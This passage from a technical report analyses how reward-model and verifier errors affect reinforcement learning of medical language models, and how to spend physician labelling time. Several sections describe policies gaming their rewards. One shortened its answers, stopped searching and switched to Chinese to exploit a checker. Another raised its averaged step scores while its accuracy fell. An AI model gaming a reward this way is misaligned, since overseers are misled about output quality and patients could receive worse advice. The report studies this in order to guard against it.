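Subtracting the group average lowers both scores by the same amount, so the difference between them is still Youden's index, J. With a perfect reward model, J would be 1, so random errors multiply the push towards correct responses by J.

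For a reward model with an 8% false negative rate and a 20% false positive rate,

J = 1 − 0.08 − 0.20 = 0.72

Correct responses score 0.92 on average and incorrect ones 0.20. If the 0.20 average came from only 60 incorrect responses, J, the difference between the two averages, could plausibly be from 0.60 to 0.80.

Dividing by the standard deviation σ of the scores changes the result somewhat, because reward errors also affect σ. The gap between the average advantages of correct and incorrect responses becomes J/σ. When the policy is right 80% of the time, this gap is 1.73 with the imperfect reward model and 2.50 with a perfect one, so the policy learns about 69% as fast. When the policy is right 95% of the time, it learns about 49% as fast. With a perfect reward model, σ shrinks as the policy improves, and dividing by a small σ amplifies the few remaining mistakes. False negatives keep σ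 larger, which weakens this amplification.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived this result and used it to predict the course of training. If p is the share of incorrect responses to a question, their simplest model gives

rate of change of p = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. When J is above 0, incorrect responses become rarer. When J is 0 the policy only drifts, and when J is below 0 incorrect responses take over. The formula also shows that training can't teach a policy to answer a question that it never gets right, because at p = 1 nothing changes.

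They tested these predictions on Python programming problems by deliberately flipping some of the rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 problems with eight responses to each, and ran every setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
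|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The run with J = 0.7, close to the 0.72 calculated above, gained 5.8 points, compared with 8.0 for perfect rewards. According to the theory, noisy rewards slow training but don't change the final accuracy, though two passes through the data are too few to confirm this. The collapse at J = −0.1 may be exaggerated, because responses that exceeded the length limit scored zero even when they were correct.

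At J = 0.3, false positives harm training more than false negatives do, but this may not hold for a medical policy that is already good. When only 13% of responses are correct, as at the start of this experiment, J/σ is about 2.3 times as large with false negatives alone as with false positives alone. When 80% are correct, J/σ is instead about 1.8 times as large with false positives alone. The programming result therefore doesn't show that random false negatives are harmless.

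Many teams also add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, training then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a noisier reward (lower J) makes it settle closer to the starting model. With such a penalty, noise lowers final accuracy and also slows training.

Training depends on J within each question, which can be much lower than J on the whole test set. In the running example, a reward model that has only learned which questions are easy could have a J of 0.5, but it would give every response to a question the same score, so every advantage would be zero. The team should therefore also check how often the reward model ranks a correct response above an incorrect one to the same question.

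### Errors the policy can learn to produce

A fitted reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so its errors depend on features of the text and are never strictly random. They behave like random errors only if the policy can't raise its score by producing more of those features.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards and concludes that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. Policies tolerate many random errors. In one of these studies, a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of mathematics questions still reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% without flips, although a different model collapsed at 30%. False positives that the policy can learn to trigger are the most dangerous errors. In a controlled experiment on arithmetic tasks, one such error reduced accuracy to 0.6%,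 compared with 85.6% under correct rewards, and another left it stuck at 64.3%.

Whether a policy exploits an error depends on how often it already produces the feature that causes the error and on how much reward the feature adds. If the policy never produces the feature, training cannot reinforce it. In the same experiment, the policy did not exploit a feature that earned the extra reward only half the time.

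Two reward models with the same false positive rate can have very different effects. Suppose the policy is right 80% of the time, and its wrong answers fall into ten equally common kinds. The first reward model accepts each wrong answer with 20% probability, whatever its kind. The second always accepts two kinds and always rejects the other eight. Both have a false positive rate of 20%.

Training with the second reward model first removes the eight kinds of wrong answer it rejects. If the remaining responses keep their relative proportions, accuracy rises from 80% to about 95%. The reward model accepts every remaining wrong answer, so its false positive rate is now 100%. If it also rejects 8% of correct answers at random, J has fallen from 0.72 to −0.08, and further training makes the policy worse. If it instead rejects certain kinds of correct answer, training removes those kinds too, J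 approaches 0, and accuracy stops improving.

A test before training would show the same 20% in both cases, so the team also has to read the wrong answers that the reward model accepted. If those answers resemble one another, the low overall rate is not very reassuring.

The evidence for this conclusion comes mostly from outside medicine. Gupta and Joshi note that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used Qwen models, mostly on mathematics. Medicine seems unlikely to be safer, since judging a free-text medical answer leaves more room for error than checking a number.

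### Why old labels become less informative

The physicians labelled responses that the policy wrote before training. As the policy changes, it stops making some of the labelled mistakes and makes others more often. In the example with ten kinds of wrong answer, the two accepted kinds make up 4% of the original responses, or about 12 in a set of 300. After training, these are the only kinds of mistake the policy still makes, so the labels on the other 48 mistakes no longer describe its responses.

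The reward model also has to score responses unlike those it was trained on. If it was trained on wrong answers that were short and tentatively worded, it may accept a wrong answer that is long and confident. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. That study compared different models and didn't track a single model through training. Gupta and Joshi consider a similar decline plausible but unproven for verifiers that are given a reference answer.

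When a weak judge applied the grading criteria in medical training, 39% of the criteria it newly credited early in training were credited wrongly, and that share later grew to 65%. There was no such trend with a stronger judge.

The measured reward rises whether the policy gives better answers or finds more errors that the reward model accepts. To tell which is happening, the team has to get physicians to label a fresh sample of responses during training, then recalculate the error rates. If the reward keeps rising but the physicians accept no more answers than before, training should stop.

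### Medical checkers as rewards

Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, compared four checkers in otherwise similar training. Their policy, Qwen2.5-7B, searched medical texts before answering. The checker then divided the answer into claims and classified each one as supported by the retrieved text, contradicted by it or neither. Supported claims increased the reward and contradicted ones reduced it. The rest of the reward depended mainly on how closely the answer matched a reference. The three checkers that best show the differences were:

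| Checker | Claims marked as supported | Similarity to reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron-3-8B, scored by word probabilities | 0% | 0.599 |
| Small classifier trained on clinical text | 54.0% | 0.600 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.1% | 0.591 |
| No training | – | 0.538 |

The first checker classified at least 97% of claims as neither supported nor contradicted, regardless of the evidence, although the same model does well on balanced tests of this task. Since nearly every response got the same verdict, the policy had almost nothing to learn from. This was partly because a length limit cut the retrieved text to one or two sentences. With a higher limit, the share of supported claims rose from 0% to 35.7%.

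GPT-4o-mini did distinguish between claims when used as the checker, but the policy learned to exploit it. The average answer shrank from 394 characters to 130, because shorter answers make fewer claims that the evidence can contradict. After the researchers penalized very short answers, the policy stopped searching in 98% of cases. A bonus for searching fixed that, but the policy then began answering in Chinese, which the checker's English instructions did not cover.

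Ji and colleagues conclude that a moderate signal produces better answers than a strong one. Their data support this only weakly, because the scores of 0.600 and 0.591 come from one training run each, and the checker that gave almost no signal reached 0.599. Most of the improvement over the untrained model must therefore have come from other parts of the training. The changes in the policy's behaviour are much clearer, and they show that a checker's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor predictor of whether it will work as a reward.

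A checker's acceptance rate can also vary with the policy being trained. The small classifier marked 54.0% of claims as supported when it trained Qwen2.5-7B, but 85.3% when it trained Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B did not develop the shortcuts seen with GPT-4o-mini, so a high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that a policy is exploiting its checker.

### Med-PRM and the weakest step

We discussed earlier how Med-PRM, which scores medical reasoning step by step, is used to select answers. In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) used it as a reward to train policies on four multiple-choice benchmarks. They trained on the test questions without the correct answers, an approach known as test-time training.

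For each question, the policy generated 32 responses and Med-PRM scored every step of their reasoning. The reward was the score of the weakest step, or zero if the response contained no readable answer. Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on the four benchmarks rose from 63.5% to 74.0%. When the reward instead depended on agreement with the policy's own majority answer, accuracy reached only 67.1%.

Using the weakest step's score as the reward turned out to be essential. When Fan and colleagues used the average step score instead on one of the benchmarks, the reward climbed to nearly 1.0 while accuracy fell to 0.9 points below its starting value. Averaging let the policy offset a bad step with many easy ones that scored well. With the weakest step's score, accuracy on the same benchmark rose by 8.5 points and the reward levelled off at about 0.74. Both runs used the same reward model with the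 same errors, but the policy could easily exploit them only when the step scores were averaged.

For Llama-3.1-8B, training with Med-PRM also gave higher accuracy than using it to select responses. Choosing the response Med-PRM scored highest out of 16 per question gave 70.0%, while the trained policy reached 74.9% with a majority vote and no longer needed the reward model. For the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, selection was slightly better, at 63.3% against 61.4%, probably because a weak policy seldom produces good reasoning to reinforce.

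After training on one benchmark, the Llama-3.1-8B policy also improved on two that it had not trained on, gaining 6.6 points on a set of diagnostic cases and 1.1 points on a set of entrance-exam questions. Some of what it learned was therefore more general than the answers to particular questions. But every benchmark was multiple choice, and a response with sound steps can still recommend a treatment that doesn't suit the patient, so these results are only indirect evidence that the policy would give better free-text advice.

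### Wrong reference answers in MedCalc-Bench

The MedCalc-Bench experiment tested what happens when the reference answers are wrong. An earlier section gave its result on 50 physician-labelled items. *Scalably Enhancing the Clinical Validity of a Task Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025), another version of the study, reports the result on a much larger test set.

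In the benchmark, a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a medical score. The original answers contained several kinds of error. In one case the software had apparently used the patient's hemoglobin value as the albumin value, and in another a script counted part of a coma score twice. Some questions had no valid answer, including one that required calculating the fluid needs of a 1.1-kilogram cat with a formula meant for people.

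To replace the answers, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve each problem five times, with web search and a code interpreter but without access to the original answer. They kept a new answer only if at least four of the five attempts agreed. This produced labels for 4,593 training problems and 887 test problems. About 32% of the original test answers conflicted with the new ones.

Physicians guided this process but didn't write the training labels. Three physicians independently worked out 50 of the test problems on which the original and new answers conflicted most, one physician per problem. Their results matched the new answer on 37 problems (74%, 95% interval 60% to 84%) and the original on 10 (20%, 95% interval 11% to 33%). The new answers are clearly better on these disputed problems, but it's unknown how often two physicians would have agreed on the same problem.

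Ye and colleagues then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same problems in the same order, with eight responses to each problem, and varied only the answers used for the reward. A response earned most of its reward for a result within 5% of the recorded answer. The copy trained on the new answers reached 71.4% accuracy on the test problems, and the copy trained on the original answers reached 62.6%. With 887 test problems, the choice of problems can't explain a gap this large. The gap also persisted across all nine combinations of training settings they tried.

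However, the new answers also served as the test answers, so the copy trained on them could score higher by learning Gemini's habits, even where those were wrong. For 66 of the 887 test problems (7.4%), the new answer was that the score can't be calculated. The copy trained on the original answers was never rewarded for saying so, because those answers always gave a value. If it missed all 66 and the other copy got them all right, that alone would account for 7.4 of the 8.7 points between them (before rounding).

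Learning to decline an unanswerable question is still an improvement. The earlier result on physician-labelled items, 51.9% against 38.4%, also favours the new answers, and that test doesn't depend on Gemini's labels. But choosing problems because the two sets of answers conflict would exaggerate the gap. The experiment is good evidence that wrong reference answers can harm a policy, but weaker evidence of how much they harm it.

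### Cheap verifiers on HealthBench

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, examined a different source of error. They trained small Qwen3 models on 3,600 HealthBench questions and used various verifiers to decide whether each response met the benchmark's criteria. They compared the verifiers' decisions with those of three expensive reference judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also scored the trained policies.

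The table shows seven of the twelve verifiers. The policy scores, which have a maximum of 1, are for the harder part of HealthBench. J is approximate and is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Verifier used in training | Agreement with reference judges | J | Score of 8B policy | Score of 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
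| GPT-oss-20B | 81% | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

A grader's agreement with the reference judges did not reliably predict the quality of the policy trained with it. Gemma 4 26B agreed with the judges less often than GPT-oss-20B did but produced better policies. Qwen3 Next 80B agreed on only 65% of criteria, yet the 8B policy trained with it scored about the same as the one trained with GPT-oss-20B. The grader's cost did not predict policy quality either. Grading 1,000 responses cost about $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133 with Claude Opus 4.6.

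Agreement still helped predict the 8B policy's score, with a rank correlation of roughly 0.6 across all twelve verifiers. Some of the mismatch between the two rankings is probably due to chance, because Plesner and colleagues measured agreement on responses to only 20 questions and did not repeat the training runs under controlled conditions. Differences of a few points between verifiers therefore mean little.

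Training with very weak verifiers did harm. LFM2 24B's decisions were barely better than chance, and the 1.7B policy trained with it ended up well below its starting score, with responses about one token (a word or part of a word) long. The larger policy still improved slightly with the same verifier.

Qwen3 8B had about the same J as several successful verifiers, but policies of all three sizes trained with it scored below their untrained versions. The theory of random errors doesn't explain this result, and the cause is unknown. A team therefore can't assume that a verifier is safe just because its measured J is well above 0.

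The three reference judges were models, not physicians, and they all agreed on 81.5% of 454 sampled criteria. Two people with experience of grading criteria checked 50 of Claude's decisions and found no errors, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. If the verifiers and the judges make the same medical mistakes, a policy that learns those mistakes would score well. The study shows that cheap verifiers can train policies that expensive models rate highly, but not whether physicians would rate them as highly.

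Its results are also too optimistic a guide to rewards based on a single correct-or-incorrect decision. A HealthBench response is graded on about 11 criteria on average, so some errors in individual decisions cancel out, which can't happen with only one decision. If the errors are independent and the criteria carry equal weight, the random error in an average of 11 decisions is about 3.3 times smaller than in one.

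### Scattered errors and wrong answers

Ye and colleagues found that better reference answers improved the policy considerably with the grading method unchanged, while Plesner and colleagues found that a more accurate verifier, applying the same grading criteria, often made little difference. The two results are compatible because the studies changed different parts of the reward.

Correct responses to a question still score higher on average than incorrect ones when a verifier makes scattered mistakes, but they never earn the reward when the reference answer is wrong. Suppose the correct risk score is 5 but the recorded answer is 4, and the policy gives 5 in five responses and 4 in three. Each correct response then has an advantage of −0.77, and each incorrect one has an advantage of +1.29. J is −1 on this question, and training teaches the policy the wrong answer however accurately the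 verifier compares numbers.

A wrong reference answer rewards wrong responses only if some responses match it. If none of the eight responses gives the wrong reference answer, 4, they all score zero and the policy misses a chance to learn. This may be why reference answers that were wrong about a third of the time reduced accuracy by far less than a third.

A wrong response is more likely to match a wrong reference answer when there are few possible answers. Fan and colleagues trained a model on the same mathematics problems in free-form and four-option formats, using its own majority answer as the reference. Accuracy improved steadily with free-form answers, because wrong responses differed from one another and seldom matched a wrong reference. With four options, wrong responses often agreed, and accuracy eventually collapsed. Free-text diagnoses should also make such matches less likely,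 but small whole-number scores and yes-or-no questions offer much less protection.

The most harmful reference errors are those that repeat. Misreading one patient's albumin affects one question, but a script that uses the wrong formula produces similar errors for every patient, and the policy can learn the formula. Gupta and Joshi draw a similar distinction between random flips and wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes. In a mathematics study they cite, labels of the latter kind lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of all labels and by 9.8 points when they made up 100%.

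Physicians' labels can contain both kinds of error. One physician's slips act like scattered errors. If both physicians follow an outdated guideline, the resulting errors act like the faulty script, because the reward model can apply the guideline to every new question on that topic. The 30 responses where the physicians disagree are therefore probably less dangerous to the policy than a smaller number where they agree but are wrong.

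## Dividing a fixed budget of expert time

Suppose a team can pay for 600 physician judgments, about 40 hours of work at the pace that Bologna and colleagues measured. The team could have one physician mark each of 600 responses, or three physicians mark each of 200. Suppose also that the responses are long pieces of advice and that the physicians agree only as often as those in HealthBench, so each mark is wrong with probability 12.9%.

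### One label or several

For training, 600 answers labeled once provide about twice as much information as 200 answers labeled by a majority vote of three. The effective sample size is n(1 − 2e)², where n is the number of final labels and e is their error rate. By this formula, the 600 single labels are equivalent to 330 error-free ones. Voting cuts the error rate to about 4.6%, but the 200 voted labels are equivalent to only 165 error-free ones.

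Single labels are a better use of expert time than votes of three at nearly any labeling error rate. By the same formula, a vote of three makes a response at most 2.25 times as informative as a single label does, but takes three times as much expert time. The exception is a set with very few wrong answers. At a labeling error rate of 12.9%, single labels stop being the better choice once fewer than about 3% of responses are wrong, because most "incorrect" labels are then mistakes.

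The team can also get a majority vote with fewer judgments. If two physicians mark each response and a third marks only the 22.5% on which the first two disagree, 600 judgments cover 270 responses with the same error rate as having all three mark every response.

| Use of 600 judgments | Responses | Label error rate | Equivalent error-free labels | Measured accuracy of a model that is right 90% of the time | 95% margin after correction |
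|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mark each | 600 | 12.9% | 330 | 80% | ±4.3 points |
| Two marks, a third on disputes | 270 | 4.6% | 223 | 86% | ±4.5 points |
| Three marks each | 200 | 4.6% | 165 | 86% | ±5.2 points |

The last two columns concern testing. Single labels give the narrowest margin there too, but only if the team knows the label error rate when it corrects the score. The team can't estimate that rate from single labels, because no response has two marks to compare. If it assumes 12.9% and the true rate is 10%, a model with a true accuracy of 90% gets a corrected accuracy of 93.1% with single labels and 91.6% with voted ones. Single labels also make it hard to study the model's mistakes, because more than half of the apparent mistakes would be the physician's, compared with about 30% after a vote. Repeated labels therefore suit testing, and using two marks, with a third when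 they disagree, loses almost no precision.

Experiments mostly support labelling each training example once, though relabelling can work better when labels are very noisy. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, flipped labels at random in 12 public data sets and trained decision trees on them. In one case, where labels were right 80% of the time and the training set began with 50 examples, labelling new examples worked better than relabelling old ones. Relabelling worked better when labels were right only 60% of the time and the set began with 100 examples. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, found the same trend with images of handwritten digits.

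The formula for effective sample size would have favoured new examples in both of Sheng and colleagues' cases. Their results probably differ from the formula because they used decision trees, which can grow a separate branch for a few mislabelled examples and so average out errors less well than the formula assumes. A scoring layer with a penalty on large weights should behave more like the formula, while a large model with all its weights trained may behave more like the trees.

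*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) derives that, on a fixed budget, one label per example is best if annotators are right at least 82.5% of the time. The physicians here are right 87.1% of the time. The derivation assumes two equally common labels, independent errors and a large number of labels. In the paper's experiments on images, single labels worked best even with much less accurate annotators, but this depended on a method that rates each annotator by comparing their labels with the predictions of the model being trained. With a more standard method, accuracy improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five. The smallest budget tested was 35,000 labels, and a model trained on a few hundred is probably too weak to rate physicians this way.

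*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) examines the trade-off between labelling more items and collecting more labels per item, using recordings and texts in which several people labelled the emotion. On one data set, the first extra label on an item reduced the prediction error by 0.58 on a logarithmic scale, and the second by only 0.22. In all 15 budget settings, spreading a fixed budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14.

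For comparing two models, however, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations that a fixed total number of ratings could give more reproducible results with as many as 100 ratings per item than with fewer ratings on more items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) adds that raters have habits that carry over from item to item. In one comparison on a set of safety ratings, accounting for these habits raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100.

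Those numbers are for questions such as whether a remark is toxic, where people disagree and the range of opinion is part of what the test measures. Three careful labels are much more informative when a question has a right answer, such as the correct dose of a drug. But when physicians are divided over a treatment, two of them can't represent the profession, however many responses they label.

### When the calculation fails

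The calculation assumes that physicians err independently. Suppose instead that they all misjudge the same 6% of responses and err independently on the rest, with each physician still wrong 12.9% of the time overall. A vote of three is then wrong 7.4% of the time instead of 4.6%. Collecting more single labels doesn't correct the shared mistakes either, because the reward model learns them however many labels it gets. The money would be better spent on checking the reference answers, as in the audit of MedCalc-Bench, or on hiring a physician with different training.

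It also assumes that unlabelled responses are free. That is almost true when the policy generates more responses to an existing question, but a new question needs a reference answer. Manes and colleagues' physicians spent about two hours on each reference, as long as it takes to mark 30 responses. A team that writes references for 100 questions and marks 300 responses once each spends 200 hours on the references and 20 on the marking. Marking every response a second time adds 9% to the total time and raises the effective sample size by 29%, from 165 to about 213, if the team counts disputed responses as half correct. When Sheng and colleagues set the cost of an unlabelled example at three times that of a label and used labels that were right 60% of the time, five labels per example beat one on 11 of the 12 data sets and tied on the other.

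Finally, a third reviewer who consults the literature to settle disputes can reduce label errors more than one who only casts a deciding vote. If this reviewer is wrong on only 3% of disputes, the label error rate falls to 2.3%. Most of the remaining errors are then responses to which the first two physicians gave the same wrong label.

In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026), five physicians answered 90 of the multiple-choice questions that six models had written in the style of specialist examinations. Two physicians answered each of 60 questions and chose the same answer on 41. A third physician settled the other 19. The resulting answers were right on 55 of the 60 questions (92%), compared with 22 of the 30 questions (73%) that only one physician answered. The groups are small and contain different questions, so the gain from extra answers could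 be much smaller than 18 points.

The physicians also flagged 17 of the 90 questions as possibly inaccurate or illogical. Another physician, who had access to a medical search tool, reviewed these and upheld the recorded answer every time. A vote among the flagging physicians would not have added evidence from the search tool. But one reviewer made all 17 decisions, so a tendency to defer to the recorded answer could also explain the result.

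### Raising agreement before buying more labels

Improving the instructions for annotators can cost less than buying more labels. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) hired experts at $250 an hour to judge answers to questions about images. In pilot rounds, some annotators marked answers down over details that nobody could settle, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers revised the instructions so that annotators would look for major errors and omissions, and the share of answers on which all three annotators agreed about correctness rose from 61% to 75%.

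Those shares correspond to pairwise agreement of 74% and 83%. If errors were independent, the label error rate would have fallen from 15.4% to 9.2%. Each label would then carry 39% more information, which is equivalent to buying 39% more labels.

Giving experts individual feedback can also improve their agreement. Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues (2019), in *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials*, asked three doctors whether a trial report showed that a treatment had significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference. On the first 93 questions, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.58. The researchers then told each doctor about their systematic mistakes and let them revise their answers, which raised alpha to 0.84. On 113 new questions it was 0.75, so about two thirds of the improvement carried over to new labels.

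Neither result alone shows that the labels became more accurate. Annotators who have learned to ignore ambiguous details will agree more often, but some of those details may be real errors. If told to mark only major errors, two physicians could both accept an answer that recommends a slightly excessive dose, and a reward model trained on their labels would then accept it too.

The evidence for greater accuracy is better in the clinical-trials data, because the answer is in the article and anyone can check it. Lehman and colleagues also report an alpha of 0.80 on the new questions when they include the doctor who wrote each question and answered it separately. This suggests the three had not just learned to agree with one another, but there is no matching figure from before the feedback.

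A team can check whether new labeling instructions have made the labels more accurate, using little expert time, by reviewing only the responses whose labels changed. An outside physician sees each of these responses with its old and new labels in random order and decides which label is right. If the physician usually picks the new label, the instructions have improved accuracy, but if the physician picks old and new about equally often, the instructions have only made the labels more uniform.

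### Choosing which responses physicians see

Some labels are more useful than others, so the team can let the current reward model help choose what to label next. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply a method from the statistics of experimental design. For correctness labels and a scoring layer on a frozen model, it would measure the information in a set of responses by the determinant of

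Σ rᵢ(1 − rᵢ) hᵢhᵢᵀ

where rᵢ is the current score of response i and hᵢ its embedding, written as a column of numbers. The factor r(1 − r) is 0.25 for a score of 0.5 and 0.09 for a score of 0.9, so uncertain responses count more. The determinant is large only if the embeddings also point in many different directions, which rules out choosing near-copies of one hard case. With fewer responses than weights, the determinant would be zero, so a small constant has to be added along the diagonal.

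The original version compares pairs of responses because its labels are preferences. In tests with three language models on general conversations, two variants of the method did better and were more stable than six alternatives, including one that picked the most uncertain comparisons. Choosing 125 comparisons at a time and refitting after each batch worked better than choosing 1,000 at a time.

An existing reward model supplied the labels in those tests, but physicians disagree most on borderline responses, so the responses that look most informative may also get the least reliable labels. A project with 300 labels has room for only two or three batches, and the first must be random, so the expected gain from selecting informative responses is modest.

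Selection can also identify which responses need a second label. Sheng and colleagues compared relabelling all examples equally with relabelling those where both the existing labels and the model's predictions left the answer uncertain. When labels were right 60% of the time, average accuracy was 79.5% with the targeted method and 73.7% with equal relabelling. Choosing examples only by how much their existing labels disagreed worked badly in the long run, because it used many labels on a few examples and never relabelled those whose first labels agreed but were wrong.

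### Sending disputed cases to experts

Several machine judges can grade every response, with physicians reviewing only the responses on which the judges disagree. This concentrates physicians' time on difficult cases, but it distorts any error rate the team calculates from the resulting labels.

Prem and colleagues measured how much the undisputed cases differ from the rest. They had six models answer 300 questions and rate the medical accuracy of each one. All six gave the top rating to 79 questions. On average, the models answered 98.3% of those 79 correctly, compared with 88.2% of the whole set, so the questions with unanimous top ratings were easier. Four of the models were 17 to 33 percentage points more likely to give a question the top rating if they had answered it correctly. Their ratings therefore partly reflect whether the recorded answer matched their own, and models that share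 a mistaken belief can all give the same wrong rating.

Medical studies sometimes treat agreement as proof that a grade is correct. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, a study of screening for diabetic eye disease, used the grade on which the algorithm and the regional grader agreed as the reference for images that had not gone to adjudication. Any mistake the two shared was therefore counted as correct for both. If an algorithm is wrong on 10% of images and the grader makes the same mistake on half of those, the algorithm's measured error rate is only 5%.

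Routing also misses errors when the labels are for training. In the budget experiments of *ACT as Human* (2025), a model labelled the data and flagged the labels that looked wrong, and people checked these. If the model had found all its errors, people would have needed to check only as many labels as it got wrong. It missed some, and models trained on the result were slightly less accurate. Checking an extra 10% nearly closed the gap on four of six data sets and narrowed it on the other two.

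A team can send disputed cases to physicians and still get an unbiased estimate of the error rate if it also sends a random sample of the undisputed cases and weights each group by its true size, as described for testing.

### Fitting a reward model or checking a judge

The team also has to decide whether to train a reward model at all. It could instead have a strong general model grade answers using the reference answer or a rubric, and use the physicians' labels to check those grades.

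When answers are short and have references, it is better to use a few hundred expert labels to check an existing judge than to fit a reward model. General models already agree with human checkers on about 94% to 98% of such answers. A reward model fitted to 300 labels has little room to improve on that, and the team couldn't detect a gain of one or two points. Fitting makes more sense when there is no reference answer, or when the judge keeps breaking a local rule even after its instructions are improved. Buckley and colleagues got a gain from 93 scored responses, but they started from much lower agreement, at 46%.

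Checking also lets the team use the labels to correct the judge's average verdict. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) derives the share of responses that should go to a human at random. For correct-or-incorrect labels it works out at

√( (cost of a machine verdict / cost of a human label) × d / (v − d) )

where d is the share of responses on which the judge and the physician differ, and v is the variance of the physician's labels, 0.16 when 80% are correct. Suppose d is 10% and a physician's mark costs $1.66, as in Bologna and colleagues' study. At the prices Plesner and colleagues paid for grading, physicians should mark about 2% of responses if the judge is Gemma 4 26B and 37% if it is Claude Opus 4.6. With the cheap judge, 300 physician labels would go with about 14,000 machine verdicts.

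With a rubric, experts can check both the criteria and the judge's decisions about whether a response meets them. ConRub-Med shows why checking the decisions matters. Zhu and colleagues had three language models write criteria for 5,166 prompts. A fourth model reviewed the criteria, and only those that all three writers supported were kept. During training, a separate judge, Qwen3-32B, decided whether a response covered each criterion correctly (+1), omitted it (0) or got it wrong (−1). No physician labelled any of the training responses. The policy's score on the harder part of HealthBench rose from 6.3 to 39.0, but its average on the other five medical benchmarks rose by only 0.4 points.

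In the expert study, two medical experts rated criteria for 17 questions without knowing where the criteria came from. The full procedure had produced 136 of the criteria, and a single model had written another 136. Each expert rated 99.3% of the first group clinically relevant, compared with 86.8% and 86.0% of the second. This is good evidence that agreement among three models removes irrelevant criteria. The experts rated at least 98.5% of the criteria in both groups medically valid, so there was almost no room for a difference in validity.

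The two experts gave 2,176 yes-or-no marks in all, none of them on a response. The study therefore didn't test whether Qwen3-32B applied the criteria correctly or whether physicians preferred the responses with higher rewards. It also didn't check whether an important criterion was missing, which is a real risk when all three models must support a criterion.

Such a study can't detect errors like this one from the paper. One question asked for a radiation dose rate, and a criterion required the answer 2.14 mrem per hour. One response gave 2.14, and another gave 7,690 because of a unit error. The judge marked all seven criteria correct for both, so both received the full reward. A physician who marked the two responses would have caught the error, and even a few dozen such marks would show whether it was typical.

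### A plan for 300 responses and two physicians

In the running example, both physicians mark all 300 responses, which uses 600 judgments. The following plan uses the same 40 hours differently.

| Step | Responses | Time, in judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot: both physicians mark 10 questions | 30 | 60 |
| Test set: both mark 40 questions | 120 | 240 |
| Discussion of about 12 disputed test responses, 10 minutes each | – | 60 |
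| Training set: one physician marks each of 50 questions | 150 | 150 |
| Later check: one physician marks new responses | 90 | 90 |

After the pilot, the physicians compare their marks and rewrite the equivalence rule, adding examples from their own questions and an option to abstain. They measure agreement again on the test set, since agreement on the pilot responses would exaggerate the improvement. The pilot responses then go into the training set.

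For the test set, the physicians work separately, then discuss their disagreements, consulting the literature. They leave out any response on which they still disagree if both views are defensible. If a third physician has two hours, the best use of that time is a blind check of 30 responses on which the first two agreed. If the first two were wrong on 10% of the responses they agreed on, the check would almost certainly find at least one error.

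The team randomly divides the training questions between the physicians, and one physician marks all three responses to each question so that differences in strictness don't distort comparisons between those responses. At the running example's error rate of 5.3%, marking these 150 responses a second time would add the equivalent of about 7 error-free labels, allowing for three responses per question. Using the same 150 judgments on 50 new questions would add about 60, if those questions already had reference answers.

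Before fitting a reward model, the team tries a strong general model as the judge, giving it the reference answers and running it on the test set. If its verdicts match the physicians' on 114 of the 120 responses, its true agreement rate is probably between 89% and 98%. That may be good enough to use the judge as it is and keep the 180 pilot and training responses as a further check. But only about 24 test responses are incorrect, and if the judge accepts two of them, its false positive rate could be anywhere from 2% to 26%. The team should therefore read every wrong answer the judge accepts, and fit a reward model only if the mistakes follow a pattern that persists after the judge's instructions are revised.

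Experts make the last 90 judgments after training has changed the policy. Half cover a random sample of its new responses, and half cover responses on which two machine judges disagree.

The plan depends on the physicians agreeing on 90% of the test set, as in the running example. If they agree on only 77.5%, they will have 27 disputes to discuss instead of 12, which will take nine hours of their combined time instead of four. They should then stop after the first few and look for a common cause, because adding a missing fact to the questions or clarifying one rule may settle many of them.
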